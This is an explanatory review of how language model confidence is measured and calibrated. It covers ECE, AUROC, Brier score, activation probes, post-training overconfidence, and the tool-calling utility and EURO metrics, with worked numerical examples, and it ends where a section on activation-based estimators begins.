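# Calibration, usefulness and trust in language models: using internal activations to align confidence with correctness

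## Confidence, correctness and internal activations

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking one token after another. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so a reader can rarely tell them apart by the wording. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a given answer is correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right.

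A model can write out its confidence as a number, or a program can calculate it from the model's output probabilities or from its repeated answers to the same question. Researchers also look for it in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each step toward its output.

### Calibration and discrimination on 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 of them right, and attaches one of four confidence values to each answer.

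| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model would have every point on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the point for 0.5 lies on the diagonal and the other three fall below it, so the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share correct, weighted by the share of answers in each row: 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.10.

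Confidence usually takes many different values in practice, so researchers sort the values into bins and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Ten bins is a common choice, but Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) use 25 in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. Changing the bins can change the ECE for the same answers. Smooth ECE (smECE) avoids the need to choose bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that smECE takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer and smooths those differences with a bell-shaped kernel, which pools nearby confidence values without hard boundaries. The kernel's width is set equal to the smECE itself, which a binary search finds quickly.

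Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination. The 60 correct and 40 incorrect answers form 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,304 of them and the two tie in 632, so the AUROC is (1,304 + 316) / 2,400, or 0.675.

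The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 100 answers average 0.226. (Lower is better, and a constant 0.5 scores 0.25. Some papers, Miao and colleagues' among them, sum the squared errors over every option of a multiple-choice question, so Brier scores do not always compare across papers.)

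Replacing each confidence in the table with the share correct beside it reduces the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.213, but the AUROC stays at 0.675 because the order of the answers has not changed. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 would also produce an ECE of zero, with an AUROC of 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this example to show that a perfectly calibrated score can carry no information about any single answer.

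Forecasts can also be poorly calibrated but still help rank problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and forecast its success on each. After an audit, 87 problems counted. The mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine problems (10.3%). This gave an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 throughout. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems with forecasts in the 0.50s and three of the eight with forecasts in the 0.80s. The forecasts had almost no value as probabilities but some value for deciding which problem to try first, although nine successes allow only a rough estimate.

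### Trust and reliance

These measures describe a score but not the person who sees it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarises human-factors research as separating trust, an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A person's reliance on a model can differ from their trust in it. A programmer who thinks poorly of a model may still paste in its code because a deadline is near, while a colleague who thinks well of it may check every line.

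Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct output and rejects wrong output. Someone who accepts all 100 answers in the table makes 60 appropriate decisions. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence of 0.7 or more makes 66, accepting 48 correct answers and rejecting 18 wrong ones, but also accepts 22 wrong answers and rejects 12 correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.675, this threshold therefore adds six appropriate decisions per 100 answers, at the expense of 12 correct answers.

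### Four sources of confidence

Methods for obtaining a confidence value differ most in what they require of the person who wants it.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | None, or one short extra query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Often 10 to 50 further answers, and a step that groups them by meaning |
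| Probe on activations | The model's internal activations | Very little per answer; thousands of questions with known answers beforehand |

A language model computes token probabilities as it generates text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can be used as the model's confidence in option B. For a longer answer, a common measure is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, but this partly reflects phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer and split the probability between them. One way to address this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token for "true", called P(True). Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, which is one reason for the interest in stated confidence.

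Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". Anyone can obtain it, but the values tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with a mean of about 98, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of values and was better calibrated.

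Using agreement among repeated samples to measure confidence assumes that a model with a firm answer will give it again. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the share of the largest group as confidence. Semantic entropy takes every group into account by summing −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0, and a split of seven, two and one has an entropy of about 0.80. Higher entropy indicates more doubt, so it can be used to rank answers, but it is not a probability. Yona and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, and a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for confidence signals of all kinds on realistic factual questions. Sampling can't detect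 a mistake that the model makes every time, because the answers all agree.

### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, about thirty in a model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer computes something from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The activation that most probes use is its value at a given token after a given layer, which consists of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter models that Miao and colleagues studied.

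After the last layer the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Token probabilities are therefore one particular summary of the activations, which discards most of what the vectors hold, and a probe can extract a different summary from an earlier point. The simplest kind computes

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, stores h for each, labels each answer 1 or 0 for right or wrong, and adjusts w and b until the outputs fit the labels.

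The researcher must also choose a layer and a token. Miao and colleagues average the activations over the answer's tokens, and in DeepSeek-7B-Chat they found the most useful signal in layers 17 to 21. Kumaran and colleagues, who worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, traced information about confidence to the line break just after the answer. Reading activations requires running the model, so researchers other than its developer can use the method only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the studies use models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

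How much activations improve error prediction depends on the strength of the output-based baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already combined several output-based signals. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the existing predictor was already close to the maximum score, the gains were below 0.005. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that raw probe scores matched or beat raw output-based scores. After a simple two-parameter recalibration of every score, the output-based ones generally had lower ECE, while a linear probe kept the best Brier score. Activations do seem to hold information that the output lacks, but comparison with a weak baseline can exaggerate how much.

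### From overconfident classifiers to self-evaluation

The modern concern with calibration began with image classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same labelled images. The ResNet was more accurate but much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.165 against LeNet's 0.049. The researchers' explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them, and this higher confidence carries over to new examples, where the network is less often right. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output scores by a single number T, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This cut the ResNet's ECE to 0.013 without changing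 the classes it predicted.

Language models at first looked better. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option by "none of the above" spoiled both accuracy and calibration. They introduced P(True), and also P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model estimates from the question alone before it has answered. For the training labels they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. (They trained the whole model along with the added output, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense.)

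The 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It transferred poorly to story completion when applied without further training. Its AUROC fell to 0.606, and its confidence was uniformly too low. Training it on story completion and two other tasks as well raised its AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

### What post-training does to calibration

Those were nearly all base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models people use have also gone through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by methods that reward preferred or correct answers, such as reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left their models badly overconfident, and that setting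 the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

Nakkiran and colleagues give the clearest account of why this might happen. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer to some class of questions and is right 60% of the time. Moving a little probability away from that answer on all those questions would lower its prediction loss. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers before generating its first token. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, though over 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters fit this assumption well. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not. Among three models in the Mistral-7B family, the base and fine-tuned versions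 were fairly well calibrated and the DPO version was not. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, which became underconfident on school mathematics, where their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

Two studies from 2026 measure how much post-training worsens calibration in matched pairs of open-weight models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 0.131. The chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, added another 0.027 to the ECE. The effect varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. Models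 were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 0.16 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers asked.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after post-training. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of these answers by 10 to 35. Part of the increase reflects a general rise in confidence, since highly confident correct answers multiplied too, but the share of highly confident answers that were wrong also grew. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 2.6% to 25.6%.

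Like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Huang and colleagues blame the altered weights more than the chat template, but their own counts are less clear. Removing the template eliminated 47% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B and 83% in Llama-3-8B, though both models still made several times as many as their base versions. The weights certainly matter, but how much the template contributes seems to depend on the model and the measure.

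Rewarding only correctness also pushes models toward overconfidence. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a confident wrong answer scores the same as a hesitant one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes this argument about training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends it to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that calibration worsened even as accuracy rose.

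Post-training can make confidence less informative before a model starts reasoning while leaving it useful once solutions are finished. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems by different methods and tested how well token-level confidence predicted success at different stages. After reinforcement learning, confidence before the reasoning began had an AUROC of 0.320, worse than chance and well below the original model's 0.594. But when confidence was measured over the finished solutions, a vote among the most confident tenth was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for the version trained by supervised fine-tuning.

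Among commercial models, whose base versions are rarely available for comparison, more capable models appear to do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a lower Brier score for the larger model within each generation it tested. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than several older models.

If post-training has only inflated a model's confidence, a temperature fitted on held-out answers can lower it again. Temperature scaling can do little for a score that no longer ranks answers correctly, and there is some evidence that post-training harms ranking too. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training, because the models repeated the same false answer across samples. The 0.51 figure probably overstates the loss on ordinary questions, since the analysis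 centred on highly confident errors and the figure is far below the range that Yona and colleagues collected.

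## Why a calibrated score can be useless, and how usefulness is measured

### The base-rate estimator

The easiest way to produce calibrated confidence is the base-rate estimator, which gives every answer the same score. That score is the base rate, the share of the model's answers on a task that are correct. In the earlier example it was 0.6, which had an ECE of zero but gave no information about any single answer.

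Held-out questions give a close estimate of the base rate on new questions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tried using such an estimate with an image classifier that was 85% accurate. It replaced every confidence value with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, then tested the result on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling. The predictions, and therefore the accuracy, did not change. The Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, whereas temperature scaling improved it to 0.220. Several influential papers report only accuracy and ECE, and the constant would have ranked first on those measures.

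Other calibration measures share this weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing a set of forecasts with their own average never raises the ECE, the smooth calibration error or any other calibration measure then known, and often lowers it. A forecaster who knows the exact probability of each event can even look worse than one who knows only the average. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while reporting every probability exactly gives an ECE of at least 1/3 without bins, because no two forecasts are alike and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

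Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that removes this incentive to misreport. It splits the forecasts in two at a boundary, squares the total error on each side, and averages the result over all boundaries. But even this measure can't penalise the base-rate estimator much. Any sound measure of calibration has to approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, and the base-rate estimator is calibrated, so penalising it requires measuring something besides calibration.

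The Brier score does this. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) describes a standard way to split it into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct. The refinement part is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the share correct among answers with the same confidence. Refinement is low when the groups are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the overconfident estimator in the earlier table, the Brier score of 0.226 is 0.013 for calibration plus 0.213 for refinement. The base-rate estimator scores 0 for calibration plus 0.24 for refinement, so it is better calibrated but worse overall by 0.014. Whether that difference matters depends on what someone does with the scores.

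### When to trust an answer

Suppose the only choice is to trust an answer or abstain. Trusting here means acting on the answer, which we earlier called reliance. Each of the four possible outcomes has a reward.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | R_tp | R_fp |
| Abstain | R_fn | R_tn |

The subscripts stand for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. If the answer has probability p of being right, trusting it has an expected reward of p·R_tp + (1 − p)·R_fp. Abstaining has an expected reward of p·R_fn + (1 − p)·R_tn. Trusting is better when

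p·(R_tp − R_fn) > (1 − p)·(R_tn − R_fp).

The left side is the gain from using a right answer, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the gain from avoiding a wrong one. Solving for p gives the decision rule: trust if

p > (R_tn − R_fp) / ((R_tp − R_fn) + (R_tn − R_fp)).

If a right answer earns a reward of 10, a wrong one earns −30, and abstaining earns 0, the confidence threshold for answering is 30/40, or 0.75. If withholding a right answer earns −5 instead, perhaps because somebody misses a deadline, the threshold falls to 30/45, or about 0.67. Adding the same amount to all four rewards (for giving or withholding a right or wrong answer), or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold.

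The rule assumes p is a real probability. A user who applies it to an overconfident score will trust answers they shouldn't, so calibration still matters even though it isn't sufficient.

Language models do not reliably apply the rule themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, asked models to answer or abstain, and compared their choices with the best policy given their own stated confidence. That confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, but the models kept answering when they should have abstained, and on the hardest benchmarks their average reward fell below zero. The measures below avoid this problem because they are calculated as if a program compared the confidence with the threshold.

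### Expected tool-calling utility

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to language models that call tools to run commands or query other software. These models' mistakes vary in severity. A model asked how many grand slams Serena Williams has won might look up Venus Williams and misinform the user, which is much less serious than deleting every file when the user wanted to remove one.

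Expected tool-calling utility was introduced along with an estimator that reads a model's intermediate layers. A correct call earns 1 credit and not calling earns 0, whether or not the call would have been correct. Only the penalty for a wrong call varies. If the penalty is k credits, the threshold is k/(1 + k), so penalties of 9, 1 and 1/9 credits give thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The measure is the average number of credits per proposed call when the program uses this threshold to decide which calls to make.

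We can see what affects the measure by applying it to the 100 answers from the earlier table, treated as tool calls. The table below gives the total credits for three estimators: the original overconfident one, the same one after each confidence is replaced with the share of correct answers in its group, and the base-rate estimator.

| Cost of a wrong call | Threshold | Original | Recalibrated | Base rate |
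|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest cost, every estimator approves every call, so they perform equally well. At a cost of 1 credit, the two estimators that tell answers apart earn 6 credits more than the base-rate estimator. At a cost of 4, the original estimator does worse than making no calls. It still approves the 40 calls it rates at 0.9, of which 10 are wrong, and loses 10 credits. The base-rate estimator can only approve every call or none, and it switches when the threshold passes 0.6.

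To compare estimators across all risk levels, Subramani and colleagues average the utility over 999 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, work out what this average becomes when the thresholds fill the whole range from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence s contributes s. A wrong one contributes s + ln(1 − s), which is −1.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.6 at 0.99, and has no lower limit as s approaches 1. (With 999 thresholds, the worst possible contribution is about −6.5.)

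They also prove that the resulting score is strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gets a worse expected score. The Brier score and log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are also strictly proper, but Hartline and colleagues' example shows that ECE is not.

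Wu and colleagues found a practical case of calibration without usefulness. They collected stated confidence from five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, and recalibrated it using held-out answers. ECE fell from between 0.61 and 0.89 to between 0.015 and 0.06. Average utility, which had been as low as −3.86, rose only to between 0 and 0.03, where 0 is the score for never using an answer.

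The base-rate estimator would have done about as well. Its average utility for a model with accuracy a is a + (1 − a)·ln(1 − a). Llama 3.3 70B answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.194 would have scored about 0.020, compared with 0.024 for the model's recalibrated confidence. Recalibration removed the harm caused by the models' overconfidence, but it could not add information that their stated confidence lacked.

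### EURO and AUC-EURO

Tool-calling utility has no fixed scale. Its maximum is the model's accuracy, and it can fall far below zero. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that runs from 0 to 1, called expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), along with a family of activation-based estimators.

They start from the two gains in the decision rule, R_tp − R_fn for using a right answer and R_tn − R_fp for avoiding a wrong one, and divide both by their sum. The second gain becomes u and the first becomes 1 − u. Putting these into the decision rule gives a threshold of exactly u, so a single number describes both how risky the task is and how much confidence it requires. Then

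EURO(u) = [(1 − u)·TP + u·TN] / [(1 − u)·(number correct) + u·(number incorrect)],

where TP is the number of right answers that the estimator says to trust and TN is the number of wrong answers that it says to reject. The denominator is the score of an oracle, an imaginary estimator that makes every decision correctly. An estimator that gets every decision wrong scores 0. AUC-EURO is the area under the curve of EURO against u, which is its average over all risk levels from 0 to 1.

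The paper gives the example of four confidence estimators for a model with 50% accuracy. The oracle assigns a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. The "probabilistic oracle" assigns 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones. The base-rate estimator assigns 0.5 to every answer, and the noisy base-rate estimator assigns each answer a random number between 0.25 and 0.75.

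With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the denominator is the same at every u. With the base-rate estimator, every answer is trusted when u is below 0.5, which gives EURO = 1 − u, and none is trusted when u is above 0.5, which gives EURO = u. The curve falls from 1 at u = 0 to 0.5 at u = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at u = 1, and the area under it is 0.75.

The probabilistic oracle makes no mistakes when u is between 0.25 and 0.75, because the threshold lies between its two values. EURO is 1 over that whole stretch, which contributes 0.5 to the area. Below 0.25 it trusts everything and scores 1 − u, and from 0.75 upward it trusts nothing and scores u. Each end contributes 0.21875:

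AUC-EURO = 0.21875 + 0.5 + 0.21875 = 0.9375.

| Estimator | ECE | AUC-EURO | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Noisy base rate | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.271 |

The probabilistic oracle separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet ECE ranks it last. AUC-EURO ranks it second. At a risk level of u = 0.5, the oracle's EURO score is 1. At u = 0.9 it accepts no answers, so it avoids every wrong answer but also rejects every right one, and its score is 0.9.

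Refusing every answer scores 0.9 on EURO at this risk level but 0 on tool-calling utility. For a given model and task, the two measures still rank estimators identically at any single risk level, because EURO equals tool-calling utility multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Both constants depend only on u and the base rate. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over risk levels.

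### AUC-EURO and the Brier score

In the table above, AUC-EURO and the Brier score add up to 1 in every row. This holds for any estimator when the model is right half the time.

To see why, count the mistakes. Let FN be the number of right answers that the estimator rejects and FP the number of wrong answers that it trusts. The formula for EURO can then be rewritten as

1 − EURO(u) = [(1 − u)·FN + u·FP] / [(1 − u)·(number correct) + u·(number incorrect)].

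With n answers, half of them right, the denominator is n/2 at every u. It remains to average the numerator over u, which can be done one answer at a time. A right answer with confidence p counts as a mistake whenever u is at least p. It adds the integral of (1 − u) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. A wrong answer with confidence p counts as a mistake whenever u is below p. It adds the integral of u from 0 to p, which is p²/2. Both results are half the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Dividing the total by n/2 gives the mean squared difference, so

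AUC-EURO = 1 − Brier score.

The connection between squared error and decisions is old. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, plot the cost of a classifier's mistakes against the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake, with the threshold set to match. They prove that the area under this curve is the Brier score, whatever the base rate. They also define a version of the cost divided by its largest possible value, and with the threshold set in the same way this is exactly 1 − EURO. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the underlying result to 1966. (Their statement of it omits a factor of 2 that appears in their proof.)

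When accuracy is not 50%, the denominator of EURO changes with u, so AUC-EURO weights some risk levels more than others, while the Brier score weights them all equally. The next table gives the weight of a mistake in AUC-EURO relative to its weight in the Brier score. For accuracy a, this ratio is 1 / (2·[(1 − u)·a + u·(1 − a)]).

| Model accuracy | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
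| 10% | 2.78 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 1 | 2.78 |

AUC-EURO emphasises high-risk decisions when the model is accurate. Such a model gives few wrong answers, so even an oracle gains little when u is high, and dividing by that small gain magnifies each mistake. When the model is usually wrong, AUC-EURO emphasises low-risk decisions instead.

At moderate accuracy, AUC-EURO and one minus the Brier score differ only slightly. On the 100 answers with 60 right, AUC-EURO is 0.768 for the original estimator, 0.783 after recalibration and 0.755 for the base rate. One minus the Brier score is 0.774, 0.787 and 0.760, respectively. Both measures rank the three in the same order, with nearly the same gaps between them.

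At 90% accuracy, the Brier score and AUC-EURO can disagree about which estimator is better. Suppose one estimator gives confidence 1 to 60 of 100 answers, all of them right, and 0.75 to the other 40, of which 30 are right. A second gives 0.5 to ten answers, of which five are right, and 0.944 to the other 90, of which 85 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.072 against 0.075, but the first has the better AUC-EURO, 0.897 against 0.891. A user who loses 9 credits for each wrong answer should prefer the first, which earns 60 credits against the second's 40. With a loss of 1.5 credits per wrong answer, the second is slightly better, earning 77.5 credits against the first's 75.

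The changing weights also change the score of an uninformative estimator. The base-rate estimator gets an AUC-EURO of 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.77 at 70% and 0.86 at 90%, so a score of 0.86 could reflect real discrimination for one model and none for another. Subramani and colleagues report results for one tool-calling task, averaged over their models. The base-rate estimator had an smECE of 0.001 and an AUC-EURO of 0.777, while one of their activation-based estimators had an smECE of 0.05 and an AUC-EURO of 0.873. On a scale where the base rate scores 0 and the oracle 1, the activation-based estimator's AUC-EURO is about 0.43. Flores and colleagues recommend this kind of rescaling, called a skill score, for casual use.

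AUC-EURO thus adds little to what proper scoring rules already offered. It corrects ECE's main fault, but so does the Brier score. *The ACUTE Protocol* rightly criticises the Brier score for not accounting for the risk of the task, but a single AUC-EURO over all risk levels doesn't account for it either. EURO at one risk level does, as does tool-calling utility. EURO's advantages are mainly practical. It has a fixed scale, one adjustable number with a plain meaning, and separate averages for low, medium and high risk.

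### Choosing which thresholds count

All these averages add up the same penalties for mistakes. At threshold u, the penalty is 1 − u for each right answer rejected and u for each wrong answer trusted. The averages differ in how much weight they give each threshold.

| Score | Weight on threshold u |
|---|---|
| Brier score | The same everywhere |
| AUC-EURO | 1 / [(1 − u)·accuracy + u·(1 − accuracy)] |
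| Average tool-calling utility | 1 / (1 − u) |
| Log loss | 1 / [u(1 − u)] |

Any weighting that is positive everywhere and fixed in advance gives a strictly proper scoring rule. AUC-EURO meets this condition only approximately, because its weights depend on the accuracy in the sample. Tool-calling utility puts very large weight on thresholds near 1, where a wrong call loses hundreds of credits, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate its average. Log loss puts very large weight on thresholds near both 0 and 1, so it also heavily penalizes right answers with confidence near 0.

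A user often knows roughly how harmful a mistake would be, and can leave out thresholds that will never apply. Flores and colleagues derive a simple way to do this with the Brier score. For thresholds between a and b, they raise any confidence below a to a, lower any above b to b, and compute the Brier score as usual. They then subtract the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. Differences between two confidences that are both below a, or both above b, no longer affect the result.

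They test this on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk must be before she should take a preventive drug, but the proposed thresholds lie between 1.66% and 3%. Among four models, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score within the range doctors use. The ordinary Brier score averages over all thresholds, so it had penalised this model for mistakes at thresholds that no doctor would apply.

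For a language model, the equivalent is to start from how much harm its errors do. If a wrong tool call does between 4 and 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, only thresholds from 0.8 to 0.95 matter. The three risk bands that Subramani and colleagues report for EURO are a coarser version of the same idea. Their high-risk band, from 2/3 to 1, would be the relevant one here.

### Comparison with AUROC and risk-coverage curves

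AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that gives every right answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 has a perfect AUROC of 1. Its AUC-EURO is only 0.755, barely above the score for always reporting the base rate, because almost every threshold falls outside the narrow gap between the two values. Recalibrating it on held-out answers would turn it into an oracle. AUROC therefore indicates how useful an estimator might be after recalibration, while EURO and the Brier score measure how useful it is as is.

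AUROC can also be written as an average over thresholds if the confidence is calibrated, but the thresholds come from the estimator's own scores. Flores and colleagues object that this makes the weight given to each kind of mistake depend on the estimator. They recommend AUROC for a different problem, in which the number of answers to act on is limited and may vary. An editor who has time to check only the 20 least certain answers out of 100 needs a good ordering but no threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) reach a similar view theoretically, treating the Brier score and AUROC as expected losses under different assumptions about how the user sets the threshold.

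Risk-coverage curves come from research on selective prediction, which studies systems that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of answers that the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the running example, accepting only the answers with the highest confidence gives a coverage of 0.4 and a risk of 0.25. Accepting the next group as well raises coverage to 0.7 and risk to 0.31. Accepting everything gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.4.

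Each point on the curve has a value that depends on the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formula

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − threshold),

which is tool-calling utility multiplied by (1 − threshold). It is positive only if the accuracy of the accepted answers exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 2/3, the first point is worth 0.033 and the second 0.013, or 10 and 4 credits per 100 answers after conversion. These are the totals that the recalibrated and the original estimator earned at that threshold in the tool-calling table. The two estimators have the same risk-coverage curve, since they put the answers in the same order, but the overconfident one leads the user to the wrong point on it.

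The area under the risk-coverage curve cannot detect this kind of error. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same area (0.75 and 0.74) and ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but their average tool-calling utilities were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

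## Estimating the probability of correctness from activations

An estimator that uses activations is a probe like the one described earlier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong. How well it works depends on the labels, the features it takes from the activations and any later recalibration.

### From answers to decisions

Suppose a developer wants an estimator for a model that calls tools. The developer gives the model 1,000 requests, each with a list of available tools, and saves the call it writes for each. Researchers often use greedy decoding for this, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so that each request has one reproducible answer.

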